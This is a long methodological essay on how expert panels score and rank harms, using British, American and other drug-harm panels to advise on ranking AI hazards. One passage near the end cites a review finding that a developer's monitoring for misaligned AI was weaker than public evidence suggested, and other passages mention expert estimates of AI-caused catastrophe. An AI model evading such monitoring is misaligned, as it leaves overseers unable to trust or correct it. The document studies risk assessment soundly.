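The published ratio of the highest overall score to the lowest was just over 3 to 1 in 2007 and about 14 to 1 in 2010, when alcohol scored 72 and mushrooms 5. (The charts print 6 for mushrooms, which would make the 2010 ratio 12 to 1.) The four-point scale used in 2007 limits the spread because an expert who thinks a drug does any harm must give it at least 1, and the maximum is 3, so no expert can record more than a threefold difference between two drugs they consider harmful.

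The type of scale is only part of the explanation. Dutch experts also rated 19 drugs on a four-point scale, and their highest average was 6.6 times the lowest for harm to individuals and 7.8 times the lowest for harm to the population. The British lists also changed, since the 2007 panel didn't score mushrooms. Heroin and khat, which scored highest and lowest in 2007, were on both lists, and the ratio between their scores grew from just over 3 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Some of that increase may come from the new criteria and weights.

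### Why 0 to 100 is still too narrow for AI

Suppose a panel scores deaths from 0 to 100 and gives 100 to a hazard that would kill a million people. Each point then represents 10,000 deaths. An attack on hospitals that kills 400 people should score 0.04, which rounds to 0, the same score as a chatbot error that only wastes someone's time. Most experts would find a 0 absurd and write 5 or 10 instead. But a 5 represents 50,000 deaths, so the scores would no longer be proportional to the harm.

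The scale from 0 to 3 fails in the opposite way, by compressing hazards of very different size into the top score. The hospital attack and the pandemic are both extreme, so both get a 3. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in the oil-industry journal JPT, gives an example in which every loss above $20 million falls into the top category. A loss of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil spill cost BP, gets the same score as one 2,500 times smaller.

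### A small chance of a catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues tied their five severity levels to numbers of deaths, but averaging the levels can still hide an enormous difference. For example, a hypothetical hazard X might always cause harm at level 3 (1 to 99 casualties), while hazard Y is usually negligible but has a 20 per cent chance of reaching level 5 (more than a million deaths).

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean level | Expected deaths |
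|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.0 | At most 99 |
| Y | 60% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 2.1 | At least 200,000 |

For Y, the mean is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 + 0 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 5 = 2.1$$

and the catastrophe alone contributes at least 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 200,000 expected deaths. The mean level ranks X first, while expected deaths rank Y first by a factor of at least 2,000.

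This happens because averaging the levels gives the step from level 4 to level 5 the same weight as the step from level 1 to level 2, which separates minor injuries from more serious ones. An otherwise negligible hazard would need a more than 50 per cent chance of killing a million people for its mean level to exceed that of X. If hazards were ranked by expected deaths, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 would be enough to place it above X.

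Adding a measure of likelihood doesn't necessarily help. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* chart, on the study's website, plots each risk's mean level against its probability of reaching level 3 or above. X would have a 100 per cent probability of doing so and Y only 30 per cent, so X would look worse on both axes.

The three-way tie at the top of the study also partly reflects the decision to average levels. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied on mean level but differed in their probability of catastrophe. If every catastrophe killed exactly a million people, level 5 would contribute 215,000 expected deaths for dangerous capabilities, 210,000 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 166,000 for competitive dynamics. Power centralization, which has a slightly lower mean, would overtake competitive dynamics with 180,000. The differences are within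 the margins of error, and the figures are not forecasts of deaths, because a catastrophe in this study can also be financial or political.

Expected deaths also have a weakness, because they depend almost entirely on the probability of catastrophe, which is the estimate experts are worst at. If the true chance of catastrophe for Y is 2 per cent instead of 20, its expected deaths fall by about 90 per cent. A panel that uses expected deaths should therefore also publish the probability it assumed, so that readers can substitute their own.

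Level 5 also has no upper limit, so it covers both a disaster that kills two million people and human extinction. Saeri and colleagues point out that some forecasting tournaments set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths instead of one million. Forecasters in those tournaments put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. A panel that cares about the difference needs at least one more level above a million deaths.

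### Logarithmic scales

On a logarithmic scale, each point is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the multiple is ten, then

$$\text{score} = \log_{10}(\text{deaths})$$

so one death scores 0, ten deaths score 1, a hundred score 2 and a million score 6. Nine points, from 0 to 8, would cover everything from one death to 100 million. Zero deaths has no logarithm, so "no deaths" needs its own code.

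The money levels in the 272-expert study are nearly logarithmic, since levels 2, 3 and 4 each cover a hundredfold range. The levels for deaths are much less even, with level 3 running from 1 to 99 deaths and level 4 from about 100 to a million, a 10,000-fold range.

Averaging logarithmic scores gives the logarithm of the geometric mean, which is usually far below the ordinary average. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to kill one person or a million. On a base-10 scale, the scores are 0 and 6. Their average of 3 stands for 1,000 deaths, but the expected number is about 500,000. To find expected harm, the organisers have to convert each score back into deaths before averaging.

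Averaging logarithmic scores is more reasonable when several experts are estimating the same number. If three experts expect 100, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, the ordinary average is 33,700, almost all of it from the highest estimate. Averaging the scores instead gives the geometric mean, about 2,150. This limits the effect of one wild guess, but it also reduces the influence of an expert who is right and knows something the others don't.

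Logarithmic scores also make it easy to combine likelihood with harm, because adding the logarithms of two numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. A 1 per cent chance scores −2 and a million deaths score 6. The sum is 4, which corresponds to 10,000 expected deaths.

The main drawback of logarithmic scales is that people misread them, including people with scientific training. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 93 per cent of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56 per cent did when both axes were logarithmic.

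They also tested a remedy on 1,273 members of the British public, who compared imaginary flood risks. Everyone learned that each level was five times as large as the one before. Some saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The second group answered an average of 10.39 of 18 comparison questions correctly, against 7.61 for the first. It still did better when the researchers left out questions whose answers could be read directly from the labels. It did slightly worse on the easiest questions, perhaps because the labels were unfamiliar.

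A scoring form for AI hazards should therefore say "1,000 deaths" and not just "3". The organisers should still expect mistakes, because people with the better labels got more than 40 per cent of the comparisons wrong. AI experts may do better than the general public, but the ecologists' results are a reason to check with a few practice questions.

### Criticism of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Companies and governments use such grids widely, and a panel that scores both likelihood and harm is likely to consider one. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox advised using them only with caution. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent.

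Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent under an American military standard, but the small spill is rated medium because its severity counts as negligible, while the large one is rated high. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times the large one. A panel could make the same mistake with AI by ranking a rare theft of $10 million above millions of $50 scams.

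Cox's most serious criticism is that a risk matrix can be worse than guessing when the more severe hazards are also the less frequent ones. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains the argument with a four-cell grid. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 then has a frequency of 0.65. The matrix rates it medium because its frequency is high, although frequency times severity is only 0.065. A hazard with a severity and frequency of 0.375 is rated low, although its product is 0.14, more than twice as much, so anyone who followed the matrix would deal with the smaller risk first.

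Vatanpour and colleagues then tested this criticism on Canadian data about 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. Even so, every infection the matrix rated medium posed a larger risk than every one it rated low. The researchers could produce a reversal only by adding invented hazards that fitted the pattern in the data. They did find compression, since the largest "low" risk was about 1,000 times the smallest. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to start a discussion but shouldn't decide by the colours alone.

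In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012), another defender of the grid, recommends logarithmic axes, which better separate hazards of very different size. But the cells are still coarse. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, neighbouring bands typically differ by a factor of ten, so the risk within a single cell can vary by a factor of 100. JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that a small change to the boundaries could greatly alter the ranking. They also found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

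Cox's objection seems stronger for AI than for donated blood. Scams are frequent and mostly small, while engineered pandemics would be extremely rare and enormous, so frequency and severity are probably negatively correlated, and the range of severity is much wider than for blood. Krisper would replace matrices with probability distributions. A milder approach is to use a matrix in a first meeting to find hazards that different people place in different cells, but to calculate the ranking from numbers.

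### Writing the anchors

Each point on any scale needs an anchor, so that two experts who give the same score mean the same thing. The best anchors describe something an expert can picture. For damage to infrastructure, Saeri and colleagues gave the examples of a city-wide power cut for level 2, hospitals unable to function for level 3, several cities without power for level 4 and several countries without power for level 5. Their anchors for unequal treatment are much harder to tell apart. Level 2 includes "systemic discrimination", level 3 "institutionalized discrimination" and level 4 "systemic oppression", so an expert could easily put the same biased hiring system at any of the three.

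Each level should also begin where the previous one ends. The 272-expert study left a gap at $50 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of that size had to decide whether to call it a catastrophe. Krisper found a similar fault in a safety standard for cars, where one level covers situations that occur "a few times a year" and the next covers those that occur "once a month or more often", so it isn't clear where eight times a year belongs. Such details can affect the main results. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their anchors could move some risks above or below a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

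People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and Krisper suggests adding a level more extreme than any the organisers expect to need. For AI, the extra level would also reduce the crowding of very different harms at the top of the scale.

Anchors for different kinds of harm are harder to align. In the 272-expert study, level 3 starts at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at about 100 casualties or $100 million. If the casualties are deaths, both thresholds equate a death with a loss of $1 million. But level 5, the catastrophic level, starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, or only $100,000 per death. To keep the earlier rate, it would have to start at 100,000 deaths. A shared scale always implies an exchange rate between lives and money, though the organisers may not have intended one.

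"Authoritarian lock-in", the permanent dictatorship that shares level 5 with a million deaths, raises the same problem, but there are no numbers to convert. The two can share a level if it only means "at least this bad" and the panel uses it to decide what needs urgent attention, but not if somebody then calculates expected deaths, because a 20 per cent chance of lock-in isn't equivalent to 200,000 expected deaths. Evidence can't settle how many deaths would be as bad as a permanent dictatorship, since people who agree on the facts may still value freedom differently. The panel would do better to give political harm its own scale, perhaps based on how many people live under the regime and for how long, and to compare it with deaths openly when setting the weights.

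### Four scales compared

The effort in the table assumes 30 hazards and ten criteria.

| Scale | Effort per expert | Information kept | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 300 quick ratings | Rough order only | Sorting a long list to find what needs a closer look |
| 0 to 100 | 300 scores, plus checks that they are in proportion | Relative size, if the worst item is at most about 100 times the mildest | Harms of similar size, such as those of most drugs |
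| Logarithmic | 300 estimates, plus practice | Relative size over any range, but not uncertainty | Harms that people can count, such as deaths or dollars |
| Full distribution over five levels | 1,500 percentages | Size and uncertainty, including small chances of catastrophe | Hazards whose worst outcome is far worse than their usual one |

A full distribution is worth the effort for the most serious misuse pathways, because none of the other scales can record that a hazard is usually harmless but occasionally catastrophic. The levels of harm still need to be well chosen. If the top level is open-ended, the expert should also estimate how many people would probably die if the hazard reached it. Saeri and colleagues reduced the work by asking for one distribution per risk and scenario, but each distribution then had to combine all ten areas of harm.

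The panel would have less work if it didn't use the same scale for every hazard. Experts could first rate all 30 hazards from 0 to 3 for the worst plausible outcome and keep every hazard that anyone rates 3. If eight remain, each expert would estimate 400 percentages for the full distributions instead of 1,500. The first rating should use the worst plausible outcome because rating by the usual outcome would eliminate hazards that usually do little harm before anyone had estimated their chance of catastrophe.

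## Choosing the experts and testing their agreement

Once the organisers have chosen the hazards, criteria and scale, they need people to do the scoring. The drug panels differed a good deal in whom they invited and how those people worked together. Some of these choices also determine whether anyone can check the ranking afterwards.

### Whom to invite

The organisers of the American drug panel looked for candidates among people they knew and among researchers who had published on particular drugs. They sent 45 invitations, some to strangers, and 17 people took part. According to Broman, five of the 17 worked at Ohio State University, which hosted the meeting. There is no way to tell whether the 28 who didn't take part would have scored the drugs differently.

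A panel can also lack knowledge of a whole area. The 2007 ranking placed khat as the least harmful drug and ecstasy as the third least harmful. Dubljević (2018), in *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies*, suggests that the experts may have known too little about these drugs to recognize their harms. Khat is rare in Western countries, but long-term chewers can develop oral cancers and withdrawal symptoms, and many users in Kenya spend more than half their household budget on it.

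Dubljević would add pharmacists, general practitioners and people who use drugs to the panels. The American panel included three people who had used drugs and recovered. But all three are now professionals, and Broman accepts that people who currently use drugs might see the harms very differently.

A panel of only AI researchers would have a similar gap in its knowledge. Researchers know what a model can do, but a hospital's head of computing knows better how long the wards could cope without their network. For each hazard, the panel needs somebody who understands the AI capability and somebody who understands the target.

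Saeri and colleagues recruited much more widely for their AI study. They invited people from a database of conference attendees, published authors and professional referrals. They also asked participants to nominate colleagues, contacted professional networks and put a sign-up form online. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. The full panel was large but not necessarily representative, as 68 per cent of its members were male and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America.

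### Scoring alone or in a meeting

The 2010 and 2024 drug panels were decision conferences, which are facilitated meetings where experts agree on scores and weights in open discussion. The 2010 panel consisted of members of a new committee of drug experts and two outside specialists in legal highs. At the American meeting, Lawrence Phillips first asked the group to name the most harmful drug on a criterion. Participants then argued about the other drugs, citing research or their own experience, until they had a score for each.

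The Delphi method keeps the scoring separate. The table compares the two drug conferences with the AI study.

| | UK drugs, 2010 | US drugs, 2024 | AI risks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One day | Two days | Three online rounds, September to November |
| Scoring | Together | Together | Alone, after reading others' comments |
| Who scores what | The group scores every drug | The group scores every drug | Each expert scores only familiar risks |
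| What remains on record | One agreed score per drug and criterion | One agreed score per drug and criterion | Each expert's answers, without names |

Panels score quickly in meetings, perhaps too quickly. The 2010 panel had to give 320 scores, for 20 drugs on 16 criteria, and set the weights on the same day. Even if it had spent eight hours on scoring alone, it would have had 90 seconds per score. The American panel had to agree on 342 scores, which allows just under three minutes each over two eight-hour days. The panels must have settled many scores with hardly any debate.

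Nutt and colleagues consider the discussion the most valuable part because people often change their scores after hearing about others' experience. This helps when each expert knows something different. But, as in 2007, the final scores don't show whether evidence or pressure changed people's minds.

The German study *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* used only written questionnaires, which 101 addiction physicians answered in one survey and 36 in another. This kept anyone from dominating a discussion, but it also meant that the physicians couldn't correct each other's mistakes. For AI hazards, a reasonable compromise is the procedure used in the 2007 Lancet study, in which experts score alone, discuss their differences and then score alone again. The organisers should keep both sets of scores.

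### Experts who don't know every item

No member of the American panel was fully knowledgeable about all 19 drugs, but the organisers made sure that at least two had expertise in each. For some drugs, then, as many as 15 of the 17 members may have relied largely on what two colleagues told them, so a score agreed by all 17 may reflect only two people's knowledge.

Letting raters skip items they don't know reduces guessing, and the gaps can show which items are less familiar. In *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* (Näslund, Ott and colleagues, 2026), 110 Swedish medical students rated 28 substances and were told to skip any they didn't know. About one in six skipped butane gas, while half of the substances had no missing ratings. *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments* included a substance only if at least 20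 drug users had rated it. A panel scoring AI hazards could set a similar minimum and list the hazards that fall short as "not scored" instead of ranking them on a few guesses.

Letting experts skip hazards makes the scores harder to compare, because different people then score different hazards, and some groups score more harshly than others. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts may be especially worried about their own field. Suppose cybersecurity specialists give a hospital attack 60 points and biologists give a pathogen pathway 40. If everyone also scores a few familiar benchmark hazards, and the cybersecurity group scores those 15 points higher than the biologists do, harsher scoring probably explains most of the 20-point gap.

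### Conflicts of interest

In the American study, most participants got their travel expenses and $500. Phillips got $10,000 to run the meeting, analyse the results and write the first draft. These are ordinary fees for such work. The participants' research interests seem more important. Three worked at centres for psychedelic research, and a fourth receives royalties from patents based on his research on psychedelics. The panel gave its three lowest harm scores to mushrooms, LSD and ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew.

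Earlier panels also put LSD and mushrooms near the bottom, so the participants' interests may not explain the result. Nobody can check this by removing those four people and recalculating the ranking, because this panel recorded only joint scores. This is a strong argument for having experts score separately, at least before the discussion.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid for frontier AI, since many of the people who know the newest models best work for the companies that sell them. The panel would be badly informed without them, so it is better to have company staff present evidence and answer questions while other people do the scoring. Researchers whose grants depend on a hazard being taken seriously also have a conflict of interest and should declare it.

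The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded Saeri and colleagues' study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the data or the analysis. The study included people from organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. It collected their answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, which let employees contradict their employers safely. The organisers of a new panel could also keep answers anonymous but publish the average score for each type of employer, so that readers can see whether company staff rate the hazards of their own products lower than other experts do.

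### What to do with outlying scores

In the American meeting, Phillips suggested taking the median, or middle score, if views still differed by no more than 5 points either way after the debate, because in his experience differences that small don't affect the overall results. This mostly holds here, because the heaviest criteria carried 8.1 per cent of the total weight, so a 5-point change on one of them moves a drug's total by only 0.4 points. But methamphetamine, crack and heroin had totals of 84, 83 and 82, so small errors in the same direction on several criteria could change their order.

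The choice between median and mean matters far more for hazards with a small chance of catastrophe. If nine experts put the chance at 1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 30 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the mean is 3.9 per cent. The organisers should ask the tenth expert for a reason before choosing the median or the mean, and publish the outlying estimate whichever they use. Discarding outliers would make the panel look more certain than it is.

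### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Agreement means that experts give similar answers, and accuracy means that the answers match the world. Experts can agree and be wrong if they share a mistake, for example because they all read the same flawed study. Each expert's score can be written as

$$\text{score} = \text{true value} + \text{shared error} + \text{individual error}$$

Averaging over more experts cancels individual errors but leaves the shared error untouched. If a typical shared error is $s$, a typical individual error is $d$ and there are $n$ experts, the typical error of the average is

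$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{d^2}{n}}$$

If the shared error and each expert's individual error are both typically 10 points, the average of 17 experts is off by about 10.3 points and the average of 272 by about 10.0, so the larger panel is barely more accurate. Without the shared error, the figures would be 2.4 and 0.6. The spread of scores within a panel reflects only the individual errors, so experts can agree closely and still share a large error, which only a comparison with outside evidence can rule out.

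### Checks on the drug scores

Nutt and colleagues made three such comparisons in 2010. The panel's dependence scores for tobacco, alcohol, cannabis, cocaine and heroin had a correlation of 0.95 with an American survey of how many people had ever become dependent on each drug. Its scores for drug-specific mortality had a correlation of at least 0.98 with death records for five drugs and 0.66 with lethal-dose ratios for 12.

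These correlations are high, but five drugs are too few to estimate them precisely. By the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.95 from five points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.42 to almost 1. The interval for 0.66 from 12 points runs from 0.14 to 0.89.

The lowest figure is the most puzzling. The panel had defined drug-specific mortality as the ratio of a lethal dose to a standard dose, so its scores should have followed the published ratios closely, but they followed the death records more closely. Perhaps the experts were scoring how many people die from each drug rather than applying the panel's definition. The death records also weren't an independent test, because Leslie King, who took part in the 2010 study, had co-written the paper on fatal toxicity that supplied them.

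The two criteria that the authors checked together carried about 11 per cent of the total weight. Economic cost, injury to others and crime together carried about 35 per cent, but the authors reported no comparable check for these. The checks suggest that the panel knew roughly which drugs kill people and which are addictive. They provide little evidence on whether the panel was right about the social harms that put alcohol first.

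A panel scoring AI hazards can run similar checks where data exist, for instance by comparing its scores for fraud with recorded losses. It should choose the comparisons before scoring and use data that the experts haven't seen. Accurate scores for fraud wouldn't show that the same experts can judge the hazard of an engineered pandemic.

### How far national rankings agree

Broman argues that high correlations between the American study and earlier ones are evidence that the findings, which now draw on the judgements of more than 100 experts, are valid. The table shows these correlations alongside those that Nutt and colleagues reported in 2010.

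| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| US 2024 and Australia 2019 | 0.89 |
| US 2024 and UK 2010 | 0.87 |
| US 2024 and European Union 2015 | 0.85 |
| US 2024 and New Zealand 2023 | 0.72 |
| UK 2010 and Dutch ratings of harm to the population | 0.84 |
| UK 2010 and Dutch ratings of harm to individuals | 0.80 |
| UK 2010 and UK 2007 | 0.70 |

Two panels' scores can correlate highly even when the panels disagree about the items that matter most. The British and American panels ranked the same five drugs highest among those they both scored, but in quite different orders.

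| Drug | UK 2010 | US 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | 73 |
| Heroin | 55 | 82 |
| Crack | 54 | 83 |
| Methamphetamine | 33 | 84 |
| Cocaine | 27 | 60 |

The published scores give the reported correlation of 0.87 across all 14 shared drugs, but only about 0.31 among these five. Correlations usually fall when the range is narrower, and five points are weak evidence. Some of the disagreement also reflects a real difference between the countries, since methamphetamine is a far bigger problem in America than in Britain. Still, much of the 0.87 comes from both panels scoring drugs like heroin as far more harmful than drugs like mushrooms. A developer deciding which of five severe AI hazards to tackle first needs agreement at the top of the list, where these panels agreed much less.

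The national studies aren't independent of one another either. Phillips ran the meetings in both Britain and America, and the Americans started from the British list of 16 criteria and added two. *European rating of drug harms* (van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues, 2015), which also had Phillips as an author, had 40 experts score 20 drugs on the 16 British criteria. Näslund and colleagues note that one senior author took part in all five earlier panel studies they reviewed (two British, one European, one Australian and one New Zealand), and they think this probably contributed to the consistent results. Experts at the later meetings could also have read the earlier rankings, which had been in the news.

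The Dutch study is better evidence of real agreement. Its experts used their own five criteria and a four-point scale, yet their ratings correlated at 0.80 and 0.84 with the British scores of 2010. They had access to the 2007 paper but didn't use its criteria. So the broad order of drugs seems to stay the same when the method changes, even if the exact ranking differs.

Näslund and colleagues also gave their questionnaire to ChatGPT and collected 40 sets of answers from an older model, GPT-4. ChatGPT's ratings were closer to the expert panels' than the students' were. ChatGPT also rated its own knowledge of drug harms at 8.3 out of 10, compared with the students' 5.8 for theirs. But the model was very likely trained on text that discussed the panels' rankings, so its agreement with them only weakly confirms them. The researchers rightly refused to treat the 40 sets of answers as coming from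 40 independent raters. Using chatbots to fill empty seats on an AI panel would raise the same problem.

### The claim that e-cigarettes are 95 per cent less harmful

The 2013 nicotine panel scored e-cigarettes, a new product, before much evidence about them existed. Twelve people attended its two-day meeting in London, where the panel scored 12 nicotine products on 14 kinds of harm. *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) reports that cigarettes ranked as the most harmful, with 99.6 points out of 100. Small cigars got 67 points, pipes 22 and e-cigarettes only 4.

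The paper acknowledges two weaknesses. Its authors had no hard evidence for most products on most criteria, and they used no formal criterion to recruit the experts. They said they held a decision conference because of this lack of evidence, so that experts could pool what they knew.

In August 2015 the government agency Public Health England announced that e-cigarettes were around 95 per cent less harmful than tobacco, and news organisations repeated the figure widely. *The Lancet* attacked it in an editorial, reprinted in *E-cigarettes* by the Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance (SEATCA). The journal traced the figure to the 2013 meeting, which it called an "extraordinarily flimsy foundation" for the agency's main message. It also criticised the agency for leaving out both weaknesses that the authors had admitted.

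Critics also objected to the choice of panel members and the study's funding. One panel member had been a consultant to an e-cigarette distributor and was chief scientific adviser to an Italian anti-smoking league that supported the study. The journal's editors added a note about another member's connections with a company linked to British American Tobacco. *Evidence underpinning e-cigarette recommendations questioned*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports academics' complaint that the meeting included several known advocates of e-cigarettes. According to the review *E-Cigarettes*, the chief executive of the main funder, EuroSwiss Health, had reportedly taken money from British American Tobacco to write a book about nicotine.

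Eleven of the 12 panel members replied in *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2016). They argued that evidence on cigarettes was abundant, and that millions of people had bought e-cigarettes since 2006 with little sign of serious harm. They had declared their interests, and EuroSwiss Health had told them that it took no money from tobacco or e-cigarette companies. They also said the facilitator had made participants support their judgements with studies, data or experience, which in their view made it impossible for one biased person to meaningfully influence the result.

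The reply is convincing on one point, that the experts didn't simply favour e-cigarettes. They scored them as more harmful than cigarettes for poisoning, because a person could get at the nicotine liquid directly. The argument from seven years of sales is weaker. Lung cancer from smoking usually takes decades to appear, so we would expect no cases by 2013 whether or not e-cigarettes cause it. A facilitator can restrain one biased member, but can't do much if the organisers have invited mostly people who already agree.

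The 95 per cent figure also depends on which harms it covers. The editorial derived it from the overall score of 4, which includes harm to others and so partly reflects how few people used e-cigarettes in 2013. The panel members say the figure covers only harm to users, which is roughly consistent with the scores. Harm to users carried 67 of the 100 points, so if all 4 points were for harm to users, e-cigarettes scored about 6 per cent of the maximum in that category.

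The American panel later gave e-cigarettes 25 points and tobacco 35, a much smaller gap. This doesn't refute the earlier figure, because the Americans counted the number of people affected and scored a different market. In 2020, public health researchers quoted in VCU News' *An often-made claim that e-cigarettes are 95% safer is not valid* argued that changes in devices and liquids had made the old estimate invalid. Later evidence supports the earlier panel's general direction, since vaping carries a small fraction of the risks of smoking in the short and medium term. The problem was the precise number, which people kept using long after they had forgotten how the panel produced it.

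A panel scoring a new AI capability would have little direct evidence, much like the panel that scored e-cigarettes in 2013. The experts could mark each score as measured, inferred from a similar case or guessed, and the organisers could publish the share of the total that comes from guesses. A headline such as "20 times safer" would be harder to justify if four-fifths of the score were labelled as guesses. The ranking should also have an expiry date.

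### How AI experts' forecasts have fared

Panels scoring AI hazards have to predict events as well as describe them, so their members' forecasting records matter. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, usually about politics and economics. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent.

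In the same tournament, superforecasters gave AI only about a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups greatly underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to a technology that changes this fast. These results make it harder to conclude that the experts are too worried, but being closer on mathematics does not show that they are right about extinction.

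Biologists have made a similar mistake about timing. In a 2025 study by the same institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but tests indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Anyone still using the 0.3 per cent figure would have understated the experts' own view of the risk by a factor of five. A panel should therefore ask its experts separately when a capability will arrive and how much harm they expect if it does, so that an error about the date is easy to correct.

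Saeri and colleagues report that their panel's probabilities were broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, since 2 per cent and 20 per cent would count as consistent even though they could lead to very different policies.

### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

Organisers can weight experts by how well they do on a test. The best-known method comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke, who developed it for engineering and environmental risks. Experts answer "seed questions", whose answers the organisers know or will soon find out. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high estimate, with a 5 per cent chance, in their judgement, that the truth is below the low estimate and a 5 per cent chance that it is above the high one.

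Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true answer fall below the low estimate, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high estimate. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges, because an expert who always answers "between zero and a billion" is safe but useless. The weight is then

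$$\text{weight} = \text{calibration} \times \text{information}$$

and it drops to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

For example, suppose an expert answers 20 questions, and the true answer falls below the low estimate for six, in each of the two middle ranges for four, and above the high estimate for six. Twelve true answers then lie outside the expert's ranges, when only two should. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly about once in 700,000 attempts, so this expert gets a weight of zero, regardless of reputation.

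The method needs a fair number of seed questions, because an overconfident expert can do well on a few by chance. If an expert's ranges should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time but do so only 60 per cent of the time, the expert still has about a one in three chance of getting at least four of five questions right. The chance of getting at least 16 of 20 right is only about one in 20.

Performance weighting also needs seed questions that resemble the real ones, which are difficult to find for AI. Organisers could ask how a new model will score on a hacking test, or how many people in an unpublished trial completed a laboratory task with AI help, but there have been no AI-enabled pandemics to ask about. Someone who predicts test results well may still be poor at predicting deaths, so performance weights seem most useful for the technical part of a pathway, such as the chance that an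 attack works. It makes sense to publish the equally weighted ranking too and, if the two differ, to tell readers that the difference comes from giving a few well-calibrated people more weight.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Even a perfectly calibrated expert can be wrong about a model whose test results are secret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, and published its findings in October 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but examples missing from the public version led its reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. A panel working from public documents would probably have rated those safeguards too highly.

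A few panel members could get confidential access and tell the others how their scores changed, without giving the details. If a company refuses, the panel can score the hazard twice, once assuming that the company's safeguards work as described and once assuming they fail. The difference between the two scores shows how much the missing evidence matters.

### Signs of a weak consensus

Organisers should be suspicious when scores converge without anyone offering a new reason. They can check for this by comparing the first and last scores with the comments made in between. In the AI Delphi study, each new questionnaire already contained the expert's earlier answers, which saved work. But an unchanged answer could mean either that the expert had reconsidered and kept it or that they had merely clicked past it.

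Agreement only on the easy items is another warning sign. Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus on who is vulnerable to a risk if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent met this test, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of the difference may come from the scale, which stopped at 5, so everyone who would have gone higher had to give the same answer. Even so, a panel that agrees only about the extremes can't support a detailed ranking of the risks in between.

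The organisers can also trace each score back to its evidence. If ten experts cite ten reports that all rely on one experiment, the panel has only one piece of evidence. To test agreement, the organisers can remove each group of experts in turn, such as the employees of one company or the organisers' own colleagues, and recalculate the ranking. If a hazard falls from second place to ninth without one group, the panel did not agree on its high rank.

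Some disagreements should remain after the experts have talked. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disputes about who is exposed to a risk, which better data could in principle settle, from disputes about who ought to be responsible, which depend largely on values. If a diverse panel agrees unanimously on who ought to be responsible after an hour of discussion, some members have probably stopped voicing their disagreement without changing their minds.

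## Setting the weights and computing the ranking

The ranking depends on how much each kind of harm counts as well as on the scores, so experts who agree on every score can still disagree about the ranking. The 2007 drug panel set no weights and took a plain average, which counted all nine parameters equally. The 2010 panel chose a weight for each of its 16 criteria. A panel on AI hazards has to either count all criteria equally or choose a weight for each, and this choice can change which hazard ranks first.

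### Equal weights are a choice

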